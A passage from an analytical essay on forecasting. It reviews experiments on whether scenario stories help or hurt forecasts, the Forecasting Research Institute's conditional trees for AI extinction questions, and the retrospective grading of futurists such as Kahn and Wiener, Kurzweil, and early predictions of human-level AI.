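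He gave several reasons for doing so. Writing out a possibility in detail can change how plausible it seems. Someone who has dismissed an outcome as crazy may find that each step towards it makes sense, and someone who expects an outcome may find plot holes they cannot fix.

Writing a story can also lead its author to questions that nobody has asked. When Kokotajlo's 2021 story reached the point where millions of people were talking to chatbots, he realised that users would ask the chatbots about their feelings. Companies would then have to decide what answers to train the chatbots to give. He wrote a section on how chatbots might come to describe themselves, and he says he only thought of the question because the story had got that far.

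His other reason is that stories make disagreements concrete. Two people can argue at length about "fast" and "slow" takeoff while meaning different things. If each writes a story, they can see where their stories differ. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that a reader can borrow another person's breakdown of a problem and fill in their own probabilities, since correcting someone else's flawed model is easier than building one from nothing.

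Writing a story does not expose every gap. In Kokotajlo's story, AI assistants played video games with their users, which fitted the plot well because AI could already play games. He told Collier that he had missed how expensive it would be for a model to process the images, and how little extra revenue a company would get for it. He could have found the problem with a short calculation, but writing the story did not lead him to do one.

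### Turning a route into questions

A route written as a story is hard to score, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, developed a way to turn routes into questions with clear answers. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000, by 2100.

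In interviews of about an hour, each person gave a probability of extinction and then usually described a path to it, naming increasingly strong warning signs at three dates along the way. They also estimated how much each sign would change their probability. The team turned these signs into 75 questions with detailed rules. One resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems do any of several things to a country's people, such as preventing at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

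To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues used the "value of information", a measure of how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind. There are several ways to calculate it, and the simplest is to average the size of the change over the possible answers. In the brain-scan example, a successful scan (probability 0.7) raises the probability of human-level AI from 0.605 to 0.65, and an impossible one (0.3) lowers it to 0.50. The average change is

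0.7 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.105 = 0.063

The average change for the pathway, which rises from 0.21 to 0.30 or falls to zero, is 0.126. This is twice the average change for the endpoint, because half of the failed chains still end in human-level AI by another route. Asking about a dramatic event can be of little value if the event is improbable. If a breakthrough would raise the endpoint from 0.605 to 0.95 but has only a 1 percent chance of happening, the average change from asking about it is less than 0.01.

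Eight superforecasters then gave probabilities for each question and for extinction given each answer. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The best interview question was about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. Learning the answer would remove an average of 6.3 percent of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28 percent for the best platform question.

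The platform questions were easy to beat because nobody had chosen them for what they could reveal about extinction. The scores also depend on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds, some made in a minute or less. Nobody will know until the questions start to resolve whether those people change their minds as they expected, or whether doing so makes their forecasts more accurate. The trees also differ from causal chains because the interviewers did not require each sign to cause the next. A sign can show which route the world is on without being a link in it. The public can now try the method through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which pairs the extinction question with four of the most informative signs.

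### Sales forecasts with and without stories

Most experiments on scenarios test the simpler question of how reading a story or two affects people's forecasts. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol asked people to forecast sales from past figures and gave some of them optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios. The scenarios made people more confident but no more accurate, according to *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), which reports a similar test.

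The participants were 68 business students on a forecasting course in Turkey. For each of six phones and tablets, the students saw a graph of demand over 20 weeks. They forecast the next week's demand, gave the probability that the true figure would be within 5 percent of their forecast, and decided how many units to make. One group saw only the graphs. The other two also read a hopeful and a gloomy scenario for each product, in either mild or strong wording.

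| | No scenarios | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average forecast error, in units | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Expected sales from the production plan, in units | 665 | 628 | 643 |

Errors were about 40 percent larger with scenarios. A standard forecasting program, using only the graphs, had an average error of 10.7.

Goodwin and colleagues traced the damage to how students reacted to the last week on each graph. They had generated the demand figures at random around an average of 125 units, so a high or low final week did not help predict later demand. For every unit by which the last week was above average, students raised their forecasts by about 1.06 units without scenarios and about 1.52 with them. The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the last movement on the graph and ignored the other. For example, demand for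 one phone had fallen from 123 to 99 units in the final week, and its gloomy scenario described a dispute with a supplier, which would have seemed to explain the fall.

This test put scenarios at a disadvantage because the stories contained no useful information. The average demand was always 125, so students could do no better than to ignore the stories. A real manager who hears about a supplier dispute has learned something useful. The experiment shows that a story can make people see a pattern in noise, but not how often a well-informed story would do more good than harm.

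### Tetlock's experts and the 158 percent

Consultants who sell scenario exercises say the exercises cure overconfidence by making people consider a wider range of futures. In *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports testing scenario exercises on political experts. He asked them to work through many possible futures for Canada, which then seemed at risk of breaking up, and for the Japanese economy.

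Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Afterwards, according to Econlib's (2006) summary of the book, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158 percent. The experts had come to see every outcome as more likely, including those that did not happen, so their accuracy fell.

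Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are usually better forecasters. Foxes judging their own specialist subject inflated their probabilities the most. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss the odder scenarios, so their forecasts suffered less. Tetlock's explanation is that as the stories become more specific and vivid, it gets "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

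The fall in accuracy depends partly on the cases. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made its breakup seem more likely was bound to make forecasts worse. The same exercise might have helped specialists on the Soviet Union in the 1980s. But probabilities that add up to 158 percent are a mistake whatever happens. With four possible futures, a forecaster who gives each 25 percent scores 0.75 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better, and one who gives each 40 percent scores 0.84, whichever future comes true.

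### Why imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains how the total can rise so far. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which depends on the evidence and examples it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

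P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description tends to increase its support, because the details remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and make the others more vivid.

As an invented example, suppose an expert considers four futures for Canada, each with a support of 1. When the expert judges each future against the other three, it gets 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent, and the total is 100 percent. If working through a detailed story doubles the support for whichever future the expert is judging, while the other three stay at 1, each future in turn gets 2/(2 + 3), or 40 percent, and the total is 160 percent. A fairly modest effect on each judgement is therefore enough to produce a total like Tetlock's.

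The students who saw a shortened fault tree made the opposite mistake, because "all other problems" brought too few problems to mind. So unpacking can improve an estimate if people have overlooked something, but it can worsen one that was already about right. Tetlock's experts started with totals near 100 percent, and the stories raised those totals above 100.

An expert who has judged every outcome can see that a total of 158 is too high and scale the figures down. This corrects the total, but it corrects the individual probabilities only if every story inflated the probability of its outcome by the same proportion. Someone who has written and judged only one long story has no total to check, and so gets no warning that the story may have affected their judgement.

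Just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did, although neither had learned anything new about the election.

How easily people can imagine an event also affects how likely they think it is. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students asked to imagine familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought themselves more likely to catch it, while those asked to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought themselves less likely to catch it.

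These results cast doubt on Kokotajlo's claim that writing a story reveals how plausible it is. He says that working through an outcome can make it seem more or less plausible, but the judgements of Sherman's students also shifted in both directions, for reasons unrelated to the real risk. A plot hole is good evidence against a story if the writer can say what is missing, such as a company with a reason to pay for the next step. If the writer only finds the story hard to picture, that difficulty may reflect the limits of the writer's imagination more than how likely the events are.

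### Writing scenarios instead of reading them

The Turkish business students read someone else's scenarios, whereas Kokotajlo writes his own. Goodwin and colleagues mention research suggesting that people who generate their own scenarios are less overconfident. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) tested how accurate such scenarios are. In December 2015, the researchers gave 40 final-year students at a Turkish university a short lesson in brainstorming. They then asked the students to imagine that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering and to write down what might happen over the following six months. Turkey made such a decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could check the results.

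The students wrote 135 scenarios. Nobody had asked them for forecasts, but their first scenarios alone contained 176, of which 44 percent came true within six months. Wicke and colleagues conclude that brainstorming is a reasonable way to make forecasts about a crisis, but this is hard to judge because they had no comparison group that made forecasts without writing scenarios. The 44 percent is also hard to interpret because 78 percent of the forecasts were general, such as a forecast that other countries would help Syria, and vague forecasts come true more easily. The students gave no probabilities, so a forecast that something "might" happen counted the same as a forecast that it would happen.

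The researchers judged that 98.5 percent of the students' scenarios were free of contradictions, and just over half got the top mark for plausibility, which depended on clear links between causes and outcomes. Yet more than half of the forecasts they checked were wrong, so a story can be coherent and still be false. The students also never wrote out a pathway as a chain of causes. They named only an outcome in 61 percent of the forecasts and added a single cause in the rest.

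The best evidence in favour of scenarios comes from a forecasting tournament on world politics that also involved Tetlock. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes how, over four years, the organisers trained some forecasters in probabilistic reasoning and others in developing scenarios, for less than an hour a year. Wicke and colleagues report that the scenario training significantly improved accuracy, measured by Brier scores, in two published analyses by Barbara Mellers, Welton Chang and others.

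Scenario training covered more than writing stories, however. It taught people to think of new futures and look for the main causes, but also to make their probabilities add up to 100 percent and to avoid predicting too much change. The last two lessons address the mistakes that Tetlock's experts had made. The training shows that people can think through scenarios without ruining their forecasts if they also follow the rules of probability. But the lessons about probability might have helped just as much without the scenarios, so it is unclear whether the scenarios caused the improvement.

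### Confidence and the width of a range

Planners often say that scenarios reduce overconfidence, which is a claim about people's uncertainty rather than the accuracy of their best guess. Forecasters can express uncertainty by giving a range, such as sales of 90 to 110 units, or by rating their confidence. The early experiments measured different things and seemed to contradict each other.

In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker reported experiments with MBA students, who chose business questions that mattered to them, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and estimated a range for each answer. Their ranges were wider after they used scenarios. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one bias against another. People find detailed stories too believable, as the conjunction fallacy shows, so they take seriously extreme outcomes that they would otherwise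 leave out of their ranges.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), Kuhn and Sniezek had 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then forecast a quantity, such as Chicago's murder rate or the world's population, over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made participants more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. Kuhn and Sniezek treated confidence as separate from subjective uncertainty, which did vary with the number and type of scenarios.

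That distinction partly resolves the contradiction. A manager who changes a sales range from 90–110 to 70–130 has become less certain about sales but may feel more confident in the forecast because of the extra thought behind it. Phadnis and colleagues offer two other explanations. First, Schoemaker had no control group, so the MBA students might have widened their ranges only because they had a second chance to think. Second, the MBA students knew more about their subject than the undergraduates did about theirs.

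Opposing scenarios can even backfire. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes experiments in which people forecast what would happen if a given scenario came true, and some of them had also seen its opposite. Those who had seen both made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the scenario they were judging, and were more confident in them. The opposite scenario should have made no difference, since it described a different possible future.

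The students in the production experiment were badly overconfident, and reading about the best and worst cases made no significant difference. Goodwin and colleagues used the students' stated probabilities to work out how much variation in demand they were assuming. The implied standard deviation was about 5 or 6 units for every group, when the true figure was 12.5 for the steadier products and 25 for the others. Someone who assumes 5 units will be about 79 percent sure that demand will be within 5 percent of a forecast of 125. The actual chance was 38 percent for the steadier products and 20 percent for the others. All but six of the 408 implied standard deviations were too low.

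Phadnis and colleagues studied experienced professionals instead of students, in day-long workshops on freight transport in the United States. Executives, planners and other specialists judged whether to make particular investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports, with the next 30 years in mind. They gave their judgements before seeing any scenario, after working with one, and again after discussing three or four. At a workshop held at an ocean port, participants changed almost 70 percent of their judgements by the end, but their average confidence went only from 81.1 percent to 81.4 percent. Participants at a state transport department workshop also changed many of their judgements, with no clear change in overall confidence.

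Scenarios do not reliably make people less confident. Most forecasters usually give ranges that are too narrow, so wider ones would be an improvement, but only Schoemaker's students clearly gave wider ranges.

### Decisions, and the planners' reply

Planners answer most of these results by saying that accuracy is the wrong test, because scenarios are meant to help organisations decide well when nobody can forecast accurately. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a scenario because it did not come true. It also means that planners need to show that scenarios improve decisions, and there is little evidence that they do.

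In the workshops, each expert worked in a group on one scenario, which the researchers had assigned partly at random. When the group found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47 percent overall. When the group found it wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable, compared with 53 percent overall. Experts who had been completely certain at the start changed about 37 percent of their judgements after one scenario, roughly half the overall rate of 71 percent.

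Phadnis and colleagues suggest that scenarios help experts find new reasons for or against an investment. That may well be true, but the experts changed their advice about the next 30 years to suit a scenario they got by chance, and getting it was no evidence that those years would resemble it. A company that studies only one scenario could end up with an investment plan that depends on which one it picked.

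Seeing several scenarios seems to have helped more. At a third workshop, 27 experts chose between strategies for 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 percent of choices after the experts had discussed all the scenarios. Planners would hope for this shift, since flexibility is valuable when several futures are possible. But this workshop also had no control group, because the agencies were using the workshops for real planning, and nobody yet knows whether the more flexible choices were better.

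The production experiment did have a control group and a correct answer. Students who had read scenarios chose production plans with lower expected sales than those who had not, though all groups fell short of the possible maximum of 696 units. When Goodwin and colleagues replaced the students' demand forecasts with the computer's and shared out any unused capacity, the differences between the groups largely disappeared. This suggests that the scenarios led to worse plans by making the forecasts worse. Planners still need to consider accuracy when a decision depends directly on a forecast.

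The students thought the scenarios had helped, rating their usefulness for making forecasts at about 4.3 out of 5. This casts doubt on studies that ask people whether their decisions have improved, including a 2013 experiment by Meissner and Wulf in which students who used scenario planning reported making better decisions. Meissner and Wulf also found that scenario planning made the students less sensitive to how a choice was worded, which is better evidence because it does not depend on the students' judgement of their own decisions.

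Evidence from real companies is hard to interpret. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may have more time and money for it. Shell's response to the oil crisis is one case, and people remember it because it went well. Planners can reasonably object that a one-day workshop is a poor test of a method that Shell used continually for years, with managers who were responsible for the results. A fair test would have to compare similar organisations that do and don't use scenarios over a long period.

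A good scenario is also useless if nobody acts on it. Wicke and colleagues mention that American intelligence analysts had foreseen some aspects of the Arab Spring in a "worst case" scenario, but decision-makers ignored it. Scenarios are more likely to be ignored when planners refuse to give probabilities, because an official with a dozen plausible scenarios cannot tell which one deserves money and attention.

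Probabilities matter whenever no option does well in every future. If a rail line would gain $100 million in one scenario and lose $50 million in the other, it is worth building only if the first has more than a one-in-three chance, so planners need to know more than that both scenarios are plausible.

Some planners and forecasters have therefore started to combine their methods. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* quotes a proposal by Scoblic and Tetlock to write clusters of questions whose answers would give early signs of which scenario is coming. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, turn this into a procedure. A team writes several scenarios, identifies what drives each one and what early signals it would produce, and turns the most informative signals into questions for a crowd of forecasters. The team then uses the forecasts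 to revise the scenarios, and revisits its assumptions whenever a question resolves surprisingly.

This method uses scenarios to find questions that forecasters might never have thought to ask. The forecasters, who need not have written or even liked the stories, then judge how likely each answer is. A writer who has spent months on one story is probably poorly placed to judge its probability. Kokotajlo's best argument for writing stories, that they raise new questions, holds up better in the experiments than his claim that they show how plausible an outcome is.

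## Do end states come true when predicted routes do not? The record of scored predictions

Old predictions could settle part of the dispute about end states and routes. If end states are as robust as Yudkowsky and Soares think, many predicted end states should have come true by a different route from the one forecast, but if they usually depend on the predicted route, most should have failed when it did. The probability that an end state arrives even though the predicted chain has failed is q, which was given an invented value of 0.5 in the brain-scan example.

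Retrospective scoring, or grading old predictions against what happened, ought to measure how often end states come true when the predicted routes do not. Researchers and bloggers have graded several large collections of predictions, but nearly all of them wanted to know how often futurists are right and paid little attention to how the predicted things came about.

### A hundred technologies for the year 2000

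In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener presented scenarios for the whole world and a separate list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. They called their main scenarios "surprise-free", but warned that such a scenario could be more probable than any of 999 alternatives and still have much less than a one in a hundred chance of happening. So it would be unfair to mark the scenarios wrong for not coming true, but the list is easier to grade.

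Richard Albright graded technology forecasts from *The Year 2000* in 2002. Muehlhauser (2016) considers his method reasonable in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each item as "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent of the items had an average rating of "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate. Satellite broadcasts to homes and the use of computers in business were among the best rated, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

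It is hard to say whether 45 percent is a good result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. Muehlhauser is more confident that Kahn and Wiener were too sure of themselves. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They also gave even odds, "give or take a factor of five", to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. That range allows probabilities of up to 83 percent, so the innovations on the first list should have had higher probabilities than that. If they had given each of the 100 items on the first list a 90 percent chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.45 on the modern scale, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent.

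### Three science fiction writers

Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, graded predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who, unlike Kahn and Wiener, were not professional futurists. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked for the study and chose these writers because they were famous for their fiction rather than for correct predictions.

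In about eight weeks, Arb collected roughly a third of the nonfiction by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, extracted the predictions and graded hundreds of them. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. About half of Asimov's predictions for 30 or more years ahead came true. Clarke did about as well, and Heinlein got about 35 percent right.

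Arb also rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that people in 2014 would use their phone screens to study documents and photographs and to read passages from books. Karnofsky found Clarke's correct predictions less surprising and Heinlein's often obvious, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel. Overall, he thought the three had done fine. He was replying to people who dismiss long-range AI forecasts on the grounds that futurists have a bad record, and he argued that modern forecasters put in far more work than these writers did.

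### Ray Kurzweil, from 94 percent to 7 percent

Different graders can give the same futurist very different marks. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil described life in 2009 in detail. John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, reports that Kurzweil at first counted 108 predictions for 2009 in the book. He judged 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and rated 127 of them correct or essentially correct.

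Armstrong was dissatisfied with the ratings he had found online, so for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) he divided the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group rated nearly all of the same statements through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which an admiring article had cited as evidence that he was 86 percent accurate.

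| Grader | Predictions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Kurzweil's own counts include "essentially correct" predictions, and the volunteers' counts include "weakly true" ones. Luu used a different list, so part of the gap comes from the predictions rather than the grading. When Armstrong later repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, his volunteers judged more than half plainly false.

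### Why the graders disagree

Many of the disputes are about what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. He argues that a "personal computer" is any computer that serves an individual, even if it isn't sold under that name. IEEE Spectrum notes that the same passage predicts people would typically carry at least a dozen computers networked around their bodies, which fits 2009 much less well.

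In *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), Armstrong told his volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, and to check whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. This test rules out interpretations that make sense only in hindsight. But he also told them not to penalise trivial statements, so "computers will get faster" would count as a success.

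Graders also differ over partial hits. As Luu describes it, Karnofsky called Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine" after adding the "weakly true" ratings to the true ones and comparing the total with the false and weakly false ones. Luu objects that anything less than "true" is false if one reads the prediction as written. A company deciding whether to build a product needs the strict score, while someone who wants a general sense of where technology is going may learn more from the lenient one. Luu scored the programmer Steve Yegge's 2004 predictions both ways, giving him 4.5 out of nine as written and between seven and eight with credit for being right about the direction.

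How predictions are counted can affect a score as much as how they are graded. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* imagined four statements, the last three of which depend on the first. If the first is false, Armstrong's volunteers would record four failures, but Kurzweil might count the group as one. A futurist who also made four correct predictions would score 50 percent if the failed group counts as four predictions and 80 percent if it counts as one.

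Splitting a prediction into parts can also help the futurist. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second part true. But the second part only qualifies the first, and anyone who expected no intelligent roads would have got it right too.

Arb's grading of the science fiction writers had a similar problem. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb marked this correct, apparently because planes have autopilots. After a reader objected, Arb changed the mark to ambiguous. A hit rate for futurists therefore depends partly on how the grader interprets the predictions, and a difference of ten or twenty points between two studies may mean very little.

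### How many end states could have survived?

Despite these problems, the hit rates put a limit on q. The graders mostly asked whether the predicted thing happened, not whether it happened for the predicted reason, as Luu says explicitly. They gave credit for predictions that came true by a different mechanism from the one the futurist described, though on a strict reading those predictions were false.

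Let E be the share of end states that came true and c the share of predicted chains that the world completed. By the law of total probability,

E = c + (1 − c) × q

and therefore

q = (E − c) / (1 − c)

The share of end states that come true after their routes fail, q, cannot be higher than the overall hit rate, E. It equals E when c, the share of routes that work, is zero. Suppose that Kahn and Wiener had a route in mind for each of their 100 innovations. If none of the routes worked, 45 end states came true anyway, and q was 0.45. If 20 of the routes worked, 25 of the other 80 end states came true anyway, and q was about 0.31.

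Patrick Dixon, whose *Futurewise* appeared in 1998, had the highest hit rate of the futurists Luu could score, at 10 percent. So by Luu's grading, at most a tenth of Dixon's end states came true when their routes failed. For Kurzweil, the limit is 7 percent by Luu's grading and 42 percent by that of Armstrong's nine volunteers. These figures count against the view that end states normally come true when their routes fail. They don't favor pathway forecasts, though, because c cannot be higher than the hit rate either.

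Some predicted end states miss their deadlines but arrive later. In 2020, a reader who reviewed Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 noticed that many of the software predictions, such as speech recognition and translation apps for ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. Kurzweil had also expected carbon nanotubes to be replacing silicon in computer chips by 2019, which was not close to happening, so the software ran on silicon instead. A grader checking in 2015 would have marked both the hardware and software predictions as failures, and would have missed that the software could still arrive without the predicted hardware.

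In a comparison of forecasting methods, Fye and colleagues (2013) found a similar difference between predicting whether something will happen and predicting when. Quantitative methods, such as extending trends, gave the most accurate dates, while expert forecasts were the most likely to come true at all. Kott and Perconti (2018) graded 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 and found an overall accuracy of about 76 percent. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, which fits Kurzweil's greater success with software. An overall hit rate for technology forecasts can therefore be misleading about particular subjects.

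### Which end states survive

The hit rates also come from people who made bold predictions, and a more careful forecaster can do far better. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of the bets on his record. Luu attributes this to Caplan choosing to bet against people with unrealistic opinions. In 2008, for example, Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and he won because the United Kingdom left a month after that date.

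Caplan's record shows that a person can learn to recognise end states that are nearly certain. But as Luu points out, Caplan's method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Yudkowsky and Soares's "easy call" about superintelligence predicts an enormous change, so a perfect record of betting against such changes lends it little support.

The physicist Gerard O'Neill defended predicting an end state without knowing the mechanism. He argued that people could safely have predicted the car before anyone invented the internal combustion engine, because steam would also have worked. He accepted that nobody could reasonably have predicted radio or television this way. Around 1980 he predicted that satellites would be beaming energy to Earth by 2000 and that many space colonies would exist by about 2010. Only a few of O'Neill's predictions were due and clear enough to grade,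 and Luu found none of them correct.

O'Neill's argument about the car is sound, but he needed a reason to think that space colonies were like the car and not like radio. At least two kinds of engine could power a car, and plenty of customers wanted to travel. Every route to a space colony depended on cheap launches, much as every supersonic airliner depended on overcoming the same drag and noise. O'Neill expected fleets of reusable spacecraft to provide those launches in the 1990s. They did not, and there was no other way to build the colonies on time.

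Luu attributes Kurzweil's failures to studying the shape of a curve and ignoring what produced it. Around 2000, Kurzweil expected computer performance to grow faster than exponentially. Engineers already knew, and undergraduate courses taught, that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the same gains in speed. Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s, by contrast, explained how the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and how Microsoft might lose control of it. Both happened. In this comparison, the people who understood the route also predicted the end state better.

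That evidence is suggestive at best. Luu took the futurists from a Wikipedia list but picked Microsoft and Yegge from memory, because their predictions had turned out well. Other companies may have reasoned about mechanisms just as carefully and been wrong. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, later said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning significant market share.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

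The largest early collection of AI forecasts consists almost entirely of endpoint forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI or something Armstrong could convert into one.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala found little evidence for the common joke that AI experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of it. They found more evidence for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones.

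Predictions by experts and non-experts looked so similar that Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no special ability to predict when AI would arrive. This widely repeated result came from misreading a spreadsheet. According to AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, the public data had a column for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", one of eight ways of arriving at a date, but no column for whether the person making it was an expert. An expert who gave a detailed argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted an expert could be counted as an expert.

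The number of predictions in that column, 62, matched the number of supposed experts exactly, and Sotala agreed that this was probably what had happened. Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups because they had made predictions in more than one place. Armstrong then compared the predictions again, using an edited version of the data that grouped people by what they did:

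| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although some are very small. The difference doesn't show that any group knows more than the others. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so AGI researchers might be optimistic because of who joins the field. The corrected comparison leaves open whether experts are more accurate, a question Armstrong and Sotala had seemed to answer.

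They also pointed out that 15 predictions had already failed by 2012, with much the same spread of waiting times as the rest, and took this as a sign that newer predictions might repeat old mistakes. But a prediction can fail by 2012 only if its date was before 2012, so the failed group was bound to include few long waits. More of the 95 dates have passed since then, and whether those predictions were wrong now depends heavily on the definition of human-level AI.

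We can learn little about q from the database. Many predictors reasoned that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain power, often the estimated power of the brain. Armstrong and Sotala call this an argument from "grind", meaning steady work and spending, as opposed to insight. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take, but the argument works only if AI needs no new insights, a premise that predictors often left out. A grader who has only the date cannot tell whether a forecast failed because the computers came late or because powerful computers were not enough.

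### Grading the route and the end state separately

None of these studies grades the route and the end state separately, and no published study seems to. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* discussed how separate grading could work, and one suggested that "A, because B" makes two claims, that B will happen and that A will follow if it does. If B never happens, nobody can check the second claim.

A predicted cause and a predicted end state can both happen without the first causing the second. Luu gives an example from Dixon, who said that software would always have bugs because programmers would always be busy rewriting it for new computers. New computers did keep coming and software is still full of bugs, but hardly any of the bugs come from rewriting programs for new chips. A grader therefore has to check whether the predicted cause happened, whether the end state happened, and whether the cause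 produced the end state.

Four published predictions show how the answers can differ:

- Kahn and Wiener predicted cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes".
- Dixon predicted that people who were serious about their data would back it up online, because hard disks had grown so large that a backup would take thousands of floppy disks.
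- Dixon also predicted that phone lines would become so cheap that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005.
- Kurzweil says he predicted in the 1980s that a decentralised communication network would cause a wave of democratisation and sweep away the Soviet Union.

| Prediction | Did the cause happen? | Did the end state happen? | Did the cause produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap communication | Yes | Yes | Largely |
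| Online backup | Yes | Yes | No |
| Many phone lines | Yes | No | No |
| End of the Soviet Union | Partly | Yes | Disputed |

The first prediction was right about both the end state and the route, because laser light in glass fibres now carries most long-distance data. Its "perhaps" also meant that the end state did not depend on the listed technologies.

Dixon's forecast of online backup is the clearest case of a prediction that got the end state right and the route wrong. Nobody needed thousands of floppies, because people could already buy portable disks that held far more, as well as tape drives. Most people who back up online do so for convenience. The forecast would be a success in an ordinary hit rate, although a strict reader of Dixon's reasoning would count it as a failure.

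Dixon's forecast about phone lines shows the opposite danger. A generous grader might give him partial credit because he was roughly right that lines would get cheaper. But he was wrong about the last step, because cheap lines did not lead people to install lots of them. He might have anticipated this, since he also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread even faster than they did.

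Anyone can check that the Soviet Union no longer exists, but judging Kurzweil's route requires explaining why it collapsed. It broke up in 1991, before the World Wide Web reached the general public in about 1993, so the Web can't have been the cause. Older technologies such as faxes and international phone calls may have helped, alongside economic decline, nationalism and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Graders who already disagree about the word "common" would disagree much more about the causes of the collapse, which may be one reason nobody has scored routes on a large scale.

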